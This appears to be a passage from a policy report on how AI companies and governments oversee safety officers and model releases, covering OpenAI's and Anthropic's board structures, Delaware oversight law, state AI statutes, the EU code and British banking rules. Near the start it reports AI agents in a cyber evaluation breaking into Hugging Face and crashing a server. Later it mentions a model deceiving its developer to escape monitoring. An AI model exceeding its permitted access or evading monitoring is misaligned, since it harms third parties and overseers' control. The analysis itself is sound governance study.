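The directors' limited time may be a bigger problem than divided loyalty. Not For Private Gain points out that the SSC consists of part-time directors and that there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Under the memorandum, the company must give the foundation reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The foundation can therefore demand analysts for Kolter's committee if it has none of its own.

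The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why a committee needs its own sources of information. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at either point. Leadership briefs the SSC when there is a release, and neither decision concerned one. OpenAI later gave the SSC oversight of its investigation.

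### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on model evaluations for the US government. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

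Christiano explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He believes that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. He puts the risk at about 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three, and cautions that these estimates are subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it considerably, and says that his decision neither endorses nor criticises the company's safety practices.

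Christiano's arrival gives an officer with a technical objection another director who can follow it in detail. It helps less with the committee's shortage of time, because he also remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models. He will recuse himself there from everything about OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government will lose some of his expertise.

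The memorandum required at least one "current" foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. If "current" means the directors of October 2025, his appointment does not strictly meet this condition, though it serves the same purpose. Unless other members have changed, directors who sit on both boards still hold three of the committee's five seats.

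Christiano wants the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC is difficult to judge by that standard because outsiders cannot see which releases it reviewed or what it asked for. OpenAI could publish the number and length of the delays without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust influences safety decisions by choosing directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it planned for five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's board chose the original five, who included Christiano. The company did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

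The trust can now appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* It can also remove the directors it elects. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that, under the powers in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive.

If the trustees learned of Thursday's objection and thought the release was reckless, they could call the directors they had elected. If those directors did nothing, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. The threat of replacement may influence the company over several years, but it is a poor way to stop a release on Monday.

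The trust's expertise is also in doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus on his blog, thezvi, concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. A trust of experienced public figures could still choose excellent directors, but it would depend more on others to explain why a flaw in a filter matters.

### The founders' share

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its revised prospectus divides the company's shares into five classes, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes:

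| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | Generally none |

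Class F consists of a single share. The seven founders decide how to use it by majority, with one vote each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders also own Class A shares, so together they have somewhat more than 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

Anthropic has also changed who can abolish the trust. In 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. According to NPR, dissolving the trust now requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

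### Protection from investors and from founders

Public investors therefore cannot elect most of the board, outvote the founders on general matters or dissolve the trust on their own. A fund that objects to a two-week delay can complain or sell its shares. Any one founder can also block the others from dissolving the trust. These rules give Anthropic more freedom to delay a release than a company has when its shareholders can replace the whole board.

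Anthropic has used some of that freedom. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Mythos model, which was very good at finding ways to break into computer systems, and in June it released a related model with additional safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay, and that they had believed they were ahead of their competitors at the time. Anthropic was also still private. Delaying will be harder if the founders oppose it or if it lets a rival overtake them.

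Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The two groups might not have to vote, since trustees who expect to lose might stop insisting on the tests.

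Founders and employees also have a lot of money at stake. NPR puts each founder's holding at more than $20 billion and the combined equity of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. Many of them joined because they care about safety, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. But the people who can abolish the trust now lose money if a delay lowers the share price.

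Fried argued in June 2026 that the investors' power to end Anthropic's trust would keep the trustees from going too far. With Idan Reiter, he studied what happened after Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, as Gioino recounts, those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream. The lesson is tentative because Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have tried such an arrangement, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

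Under the new rules, the trustees have to worry less about outside investors and more about the founders. This gives limited help to a safety officer whose dispute is with Amodei, a founder. But Amodei has only one vote of seven, and he needs the support of every other founder before he can threaten to dissolve the trust.

One of those founders, Jared Kaplan, may still be the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If he is, the RSO could veto the trust's abolition and would be much harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but would also own more than $20 billion of the company whose releases he approves. An RSO without such wealth would gain less from a launch but would probably have less power to resist one. Anthropic could reduce that trade-off by giving its independent directors a say over the RSO's dismissal.

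### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Narasimhan's industry has long experience proving that products are safe before selling them, which could help him question a test report with too little evidence. Neither man has a background in AI research comparable to Kolter's or Christiano's, and Narasimhan also has a large company to run.

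Unlike the SSC, the committee has no published authority to halt a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for leaving such decisions to the board. Under the ordinary procedure, the chief executive and the RSO approve Risk Reports. The committee can presumably ask either of them difficult questions and take its concerns to the full board.

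Other committees could affect the officer's career. The compensation committee's members are all independent directors, which may help if that committee sets the RSO's pay. The nominating committee is less independent because Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on it. Nasdaq allows this because the trust controls most board seats, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" that is exempt from some requirements.

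### Companies with a controlling owner

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its shareholder votes. Elon Musk holds a similar position at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes. Directors at these companies can question the chief executive, but they risk losing their seats at the next election if they vote to delay a release against his wishes. A safety officer who appeals to the board is therefore asking directors to overrule the person they depend on for their seats.

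Alphabet, Google's parent company, differs in that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes, but neither is chief executive. An officer who lost an argument with the chief executive could in principle appeal to someone who did not make the decision and has the power to reverse it, though Page and Brin might not agree to hear the appeal.

An owner with full control can also be good for safety. Nobody can dismiss Zuckerberg for missing a quarter's revenue target, so he can accept a long delay if he wants one, and the officer has to persuade only one person. But if that person refuses, the officer has no one else to appeal to. Shareholders have been in a similar position. The Straits Times reports that activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up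 to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

Anthropic's founders have a comparable majority on general matters, but they must agree among themselves, and the trust chooses most of the board. KSL reports that once most founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will need more than one election to replace all the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trustees' knowledge of AI safety will then matter much more than it does while the founders are in charge.

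### Direct lines to the board

OpenAI comes closest to giving safety staff direct access to their overseers. The SSC has regular contact with representatives of the safety teams, its chair can attend the company's board meetings, and it can ask for the SAG's records. The committee can therefore look for objections itself. But OpenAI's published rules give the officer no right to convene the committee, speak to it without executives present or pause a release until the committee answers.

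At Anthropic, Risk Reports ordinarily reach the directors and trustees only after the decision. The published rules also do not specify whether the RSO can meet the safety and risk committee alone. Neither company has published a rule requiring directors to approve the appointment, pay or dismissal of its senior safety staff. The 2025 frameworks of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI described no executive risk officer, and so gave no such officer a right of access.

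Complaints about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must reach at least one of the company's directors, but the RSO has no equivalent written route for complaints about the chief executive.

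## Governments and courts as the officer's superiors

Shareholders can take a company's directors and officers to court over a safety failure, and several governments now regulate how AI companies manage dangerous models. Some of these rules place a duty on the company, and others on the officer personally. When a company breaks its duty, it pays, and it decides whether the officer also faces consequences. When an officer breaks a personal duty, a court can make the officer pay damages, or a regulator can fine them or bar them from the job. The new AI laws in America and Europe punish companies, while Delaware's company law and Britain's banking rules can also hold individuals responsible.

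### Delaware's duty of oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors and officers owe them. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee whether their company obeys the law. Directors can breach this duty by never setting up a system to inform them of legal and other central risks, or by ignoring "red flags", which are clear warnings of illegal conduct or of serious harm to the company.

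In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* that oversight is part of a director's duty of loyalty, not the duty of care. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that Delaware companies routinely adopt charter clauses that excuse directors from paying damages for careless mistakes, but these clauses cannot excuse disloyalty. A director who knowingly disregards the need for oversight can therefore be personally liable.

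*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream killed three people in a listeria outbreak. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a board must itself oversee any risk critical to the company's business, which for an ice cream maker includes food safety. A court would probably apply the same rule to catastrophic misuse at a company whose models could help with weapons work. But *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

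*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, January 2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources, for letting a culture of sexual harassment develop and for harassing employees himself. Fairhurst argued that Delaware law did not recognise oversight claims against officers, but the court disagreed. Under the ruling, officers must try in good faith to gather the information that they and the board need. They must also deal with red flags in their own area or report them upward, and they cannot ignore credible evidence of lawbreaking because it concerns another part of the company.

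The scope of an officer's oversight duty depends on the job. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Potentially Unfinished Leadership Business from the McDonald's Decisions* (2023) notes that the court expected a chief executive and a chief compliance officer to have oversight duties across the company. In a later case about the drug maker Teligent, the court let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, shareholders alleged that both were responsible for complying with drug regulations and had failed to tell the board about known problems. The court dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer because drug regulation was not a core part of that job.

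For a safety officer with a senior executive post, this comes close to a legal duty to speak up. The officer in the Thursday case reported upward by sending the chief executive a written objection. It is less clear whether that would be enough if the officer knew the chief executive had kept the objection from the board. In the McDonald's case, Fairhurst's failure to report to the directors was one of the facts supporting an inference of bad faith. An officer with a serious warning therefore has a legal reason to send it to the board as well, even if company policy provides no procedure for doing so.

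But the duty applies to corporate officers, and many of the safety officers this report covers may not legally be corporate officers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could be an ordinary employee, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a staff committee. A court might find that only their superiors owe the duty.

### Why oversight suits seldom succeed

A plaintiff has to prove bad faith, which in a claim about red flags means showing that the officer knew of misconduct and consciously failed to act. The failure must also be sustained, systematic or striking enough to count as disloyal. Even gross negligence is not enough. If the officer in the Thursday case honestly but foolishly decided that the hole in the filter was harmless, and a disaster followed, an oversight claim would probably fail.

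The same standard applies to directors and officers. In *Segway v. Cai*, a company sued one of its former officers. Sidley's *Bad Things Can Happen to Corporations* (2024) reports that the judge rejected the "misimpression" that such a claim is easier to plead against an officer than against a director.

Shareholders face another obstacle because the claim belongs to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the matter impartially. This requirement ended the McDonald's case. On 1 March 2023, five weeks after ruling that officers owe the duty, the same judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's nine directors because they had either responded to the red flags or not ignored them in bad faith (Duane Morris, 2023). The directors no longer faced a serious risk of liability, so the shareholders could not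 show that asking the board would have been futile. For that reason, the judge also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, which was otherwise strong enough to proceed.

The board usually decides whether the company sues a safety officer. Directors who relied on the officer in good faith could bring a claim after a disaster, while shareholders who blame the officer but cannot implicate the directors have little chance.

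A decision about Boeing in August 2026 shows how much a board can know without being liable. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed hundreds of people. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing aircraft in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts, and eight people suffered minor injuries. A Federal Aviation Administration audit then identified 97 alleged breaches of the agency's rules. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers, listing 95 pages of warnings that they said the board had ignored.

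Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed every claim. The board had an expert safety committee, discussed safety at each meeting and received regular reports on manufacturing problems. She saw the reports as evidence that the oversight system was working and reasoned that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She considered the response to the reported risks a business decision and would not second-guess it without signs that the directors had knowingly broken the law or ignored a clear warning of disaster.

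In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026) welcome the decision as a reward for conscientious boards, though their law firm represents Boeing. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026) consider the decision narrower than other recent rulings. They add that the facts favoured the board, which had spent years trying to repair Boeing's safety culture, and that the accident caused only minor injuries.

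They contrast it with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. The judge accepted that a complaint from a disgruntled former executive could be a red flag, and that several weak warnings could together amount to one. The directors had not ignored the problem, but they took a year and a half to end an illegal practice. The judge inferred that they had deliberately kept it going while looking for a way to replace the revenue.

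These cases suggest how a court would treat the board's decision if the Thursday objection reaches it. If the directors question the testers, conclude that the filter is good enough and approve a Monday release that turns out badly, a court would probably treat that as a business judgement. A suit would be much stronger if the minutes showed that the directors knew the release was illegal and put off the repair until after a profitable launch. The officer's written objection matters most in the second situation because it helps prove what the directors knew.

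Few of these claims reach trial. An $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, and Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that it was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to get that far. The parties settled within days. The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026, more than ten years after the outbreak. A Blue Bell vice president testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011 and that its then chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). The directors were still very likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

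The duty therefore seems to have its main effect before any lawsuit. Company lawyers advise boards to set up safety committees, ask for regular reports and keep minutes, because these steps protect directors if they are sued. An officer is more likely to be heard as a result, but Delaware law does not require the directors to agree.

Some companies can also avoid Delaware's courts. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) describes Nevada and Texas as the Chancery Court's competitors, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

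### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

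The framework required by SB 53 must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, checks its safeguards before releasing a model, and uses outside assessors. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure these things happen, but the company chooses those practices. The law does not require a safety officer, specify anyone's powers, or give the board a role in releases. A company that lets its chief executive overrule every objection could comply if its framework allows that.

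California law turns a company's promises into legal duties. Under *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to false statements about catastrophic risk and to missing reports. California's attorney general enforces these penalties, separately from the October 2025 memorandum with OpenAI. The penalties apply to the company, not to a chief executive who orders a release or an officer who approves it.

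In the Thursday case, if the framework promises a filter of a certain strength, the officer could now argue that releasing the model would break the law as well as company policy. That may also make a later suit in Delaware more plausible, because judges there treat knowing illegality more severely than a bad business decision. The fine itself is a modest threat, since one million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a valuable launch could easily be worth more.

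A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could weaken a rule and release a model before the public learned of the change. At Anthropic, the board would have to approve the change first.

### Protection for safety staff in California

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This describes most safety officers who are employees. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior that the company has violated the Act, or that its work creates a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting this, and they can sue if it does.

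Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must give an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. An RSO who accuses Anthropic's chief executive of violating the Act can therefore reach the other directors through this channel, which the company's own policy does not provide for.

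The route is too slow for the Thursday dispute, since a quarterly report could arrive three months after Monday. Anonymity may also offer little protection when only one person tests the filter. An officer in a hurry would do better to contact the attorney general directly, but would need grounds to believe that the danger is substantial or that the company has broken the Act. An honest disagreement about how much a two-week delay matters might not qualify.

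California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 may not have met any of these conditions.

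Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The campaign group expects the state to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This makes the safety officer more important, and more exposed, because the officer may be the only person outside top management who knows of a breach.

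### New York, Illinois and outside auditors

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of California's law and New York's amended law. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could serve as a forum if its staff ask follow-up questions.

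Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It regulates the auditors' access and the publication of results (summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine also counts stronger duties around internal whistleblower reports among the law's distinctive features.

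An audit would partly address the objection to SB 53. An auditor with access to the Thursday memo could ask why the company released the model on Monday, without waiting for a whistleblower. But the company hires the auditor and decides what it commits to in its framework. If the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, the auditor could find that the company followed it even if the chief executive overruled the safety officer.

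Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state must identify federal rules at least substantially equivalent to parts of SB 315, and a company could satisfy those parts by following the federal rules instead. The audit would then depend on how strictly Illinois judges equivalence.

Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. New York sets the same maximums.

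| Law or code | Internal governance | Outside audit | Who can be punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company describes its own practices | Not required | The developer, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Not required | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Every year | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
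| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | The company assigns responsibilities at each level | Where appropriate | The company, under the EU's AI Act |

### Responsibility under the European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating the officer's job. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

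In Commitment 8, signatories promise to assign responsibility for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code divides the work into four jobs:

- a board committee or similar body oversees how the company manages the risk
- senior managers own the risk in their parts of the business
- at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work
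- somebody, such as the head of internal audit, gives the overseers assurance that the whole process is adequate.

The Code does not let the executive who monitors the work also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. None of the three state laws has such a rule. If Jared Kaplan is still both RSO and chief science officer at Anthropic, the company would probably need to give the Code's monitoring job to somebody else.

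Signatories also promise to give the people in these jobs enough money, staff and information, and not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The Code lets companies decide who does the assurance work and how. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, emphasise that the results of this work must go to the board or an equivalent body. They also found little evidence that the outside checks companies commission cover governance as a whole, rather than just particular models and security systems.

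Responsibility under the Code is still a task assigned within the company. The regulator does not approve the person who gets it, and the Code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That could be far more than any of the American penalties, but the company, not the executive, would pay it.

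### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, which would give safety officers a way to be heard outside management at companies that now lack one.

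The accord is voluntary, so the companies can abandon it, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". If Clayton's group receives the auditors' findings and can demand answers, it might become a body that the companies answer to. Otherwise they will report on the accord only to their own boards.

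### Chief AI officers in US agencies

Officers inside government have a clearer chain of command. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how federal agencies run, set the current rules in memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025. The memorandum gave every agency head 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. At large departments, the deputy secretary or an equivalent chairs a board that coordinates the use of AI, and the chief AI officer helps run the board.

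The officer has to promote AI and manage its risks. The White House described the redesigned post as that of a "change agent" and AI advocate, which suggests it cares more about promotion. The two duties can be compatible, because an officer who knows what the agency wants to buy can ask for tests early. But an officer whose superiors count new AI systems as successes has a reason to overlook weaknesses in a system that is ready to launch.

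OMB sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An AI tool that helps decide who receives a benefit would usually qualify. The agency must:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely effects in writing
- monitor it for harm
- train the people who operate it
- keep suitable human oversight
- give people affected by a decision a way to appeal
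- consult users and consider their feedback.

Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these minimum practices and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, where mistakes could be especially dangerous.

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency keeps a central record of waivers and reports them to OMB. The officer has more power here than OpenAI's safety staff have over a release, since the agency needs the officer's written decision. The officer who grants exceptions is also charged with promoting AI. Similarly, Anthropic's RSO interprets the policy that limits the RSO's own approvals.

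The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 1,110 uses of AI at eleven agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier, so each officer has many more systems to watch. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that its health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of AI chat tools that staff used in patient care. Although the department had the chief AI officer that OMB requires, officials had authorised the tools through informal cooperation between that officer and another AI leader, without involving the department's patient safety centre.

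The AI inventories that agencies publish each year can also reveal problems. In its 2025 inventory, the Department of Homeland Security listed a facial recognition app as high-impact and already in use, but its immigration enforcement agency had not finished the impact assessment that the memorandum requires before deployment. This was not necessarily a breach, because the deadline for the minimum practices had not yet passed. Still, outsiders could check a named system against a specific rule, which is hard to do with an AI company's Risk Report.

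The chief AI officer faces no fine under the waiver rules or the minimum practices, and citizens cannot sue to enforce the memorandum. OMB can press the agency, and the agency head can replace the officer. An officer who refuses a waiver that the head wants therefore depends on the support of OMB, which has told agencies to adopt AI faster.

### Named managers in British banking

Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime in 2016, after a parliamentary commission complained that regulators had struggled to hold any individual responsible for the failures of the financial crisis. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority must approve a bank's most senior managers before they start. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank draws up a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so it has to decide who is responsible for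 a risk before anything goes wrong.

A regulator can punish a manager if the bank broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. The regulator has to prove this but does not have to prove bad faith, so it can punish careless managers whom a Delaware court would not hold liable.

The Thursday dispute resembles the case of Carlos Abarca, who was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not making sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. The Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

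Under such a regime, an AI company would have to decide in advance whether the chief executive, the safety officer or both were responsible for checking the filter. If the chief executive accepted that responsibility and released the model on Monday without a good answer to the objection, the regulator could fine the chief executive personally. The officer would face the same risk if they accepted an engineer's assurance that the filter worked and did not ask for the test results.

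The regime can also protect people who raise concerns. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Barclays later cut his bonus too. Few American chief executives risk such a fine from a regulator for trying to identify a critic.

There is less evidence that the regime prevents failures. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have reasons to tell their regulator so. The authorities have completed few cases against senior managers, and the investigation of Abarca took five years. In July 2025 the government and both regulators proposed to simplify the regime because of its cost and the time it takes to approve appointments.

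Personal liability could also make an AI safety officer too cautious, and good candidates may refuse the job. The British test reduces this problem because managers are liable for failing to take reasonable steps, not for a bad result alone. It would be harder to apply to AI, because banks have had decades to work out what a reasonable check looks like, while AI companies still disagree about how strong a filter against weapons work needs to be.

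## Performance tests set from above

British regulators judge bank managers by whether they took reasonable steps. An AI company that judged its safety officer this way would first have to decide which steps count as reasonable. One option is a performance test, a measurable standard that a principal uses to judge an officer's work or a model's readiness. Suppose the company in the Thursday case had promised to release a model only if skilled testers needed at least 40 hours to get past its filter, and its testers needed six. The officer could cite both numbers, and the chief executive could release the model on Monday only by breaking the promise. But this protects the officer only if the chief executive can't lower the 40-hour threshold before the release.

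### Who controls a test

Some tests, such as a capability threshold or a minimum strength for a filter, measure the model. Others measure the officer's work, such as whether the officer met a deadline, reached a published goal or followed the required procedure. A company can tie pay to either kind of result.

The table shows who controls four tests at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | Who sets it | Who runs it | Who scores it | Who may change it |
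|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | The chief executive and the RSO propose them, and the board approves | Anthropic's subject experts | The chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves after consulting the LTBT |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | The SAG | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's safety roadmap goals | Anthropic | The teams that do the work | Anthropic | Anthropic, which must report changes |
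| Anthropic's yearly review of procedure | Anthropic, through its policy | Outside reviewers | Outside reviewers | Anthropic, by changing its policy |

Few of these tests are set entirely from above. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps set, score and interpret the thresholds. The main check is the board's vote, which covers the wording of a threshold but usually not the judgement that a model has not reached it.

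Neither company's safety framework appears to tie anyone's pay to a safety result. Microsoft has tied pay to cybersecurity: its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their work in that area. The board's compensation committee scores that work, though it presumably relies on management for much of the evidence. Officers who own shares as employees may gain more from approving a deployment than any bonus would pay them for objecting to one, although nobody designed the shares as a performance test.

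### The multitask problem

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom explained how a good measure of one task can make an employee's overall work worse. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers have a reason to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which are much harder to score.

A safety officer could face the same choice. Suppose the officer has 10 hours to divide between measured work *m*, such as running tests on the board's list, and unmeasured work *u*, such as looking for dangers that nobody has listed. The work is worth this much to the board:

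value = 2√m + 4√u

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before. The best split is therefore the one where another minute would add the same value on either task. That happens when *u* is four times *m*, so the officer should spend 2 hours on measured work and 8 on unmeasured work, for a value of about 14.1. An even split is only slightly worse, at 13.4.

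Suppose the board pays a bonus for measured work alone. An officer who cares only about the bonus spends all 10 hours on the listed tests, and the value falls to 6.3. The board loses more than half of the value it could have had, even though its records show more measured work than before.

The example assumes that the officer has a fixed number of hours, dislikes neither task more than the other and responds only to money. It also assumes that the board observes *m* perfectly and *u* not at all, and that time spent on one task does nothing for the other. The numbers 2 and 4 are invented. Real officers usually care about safety for its own sake, and running a listed test may reveal an unlisted danger, so a bonus would probably do less damage than in the example.

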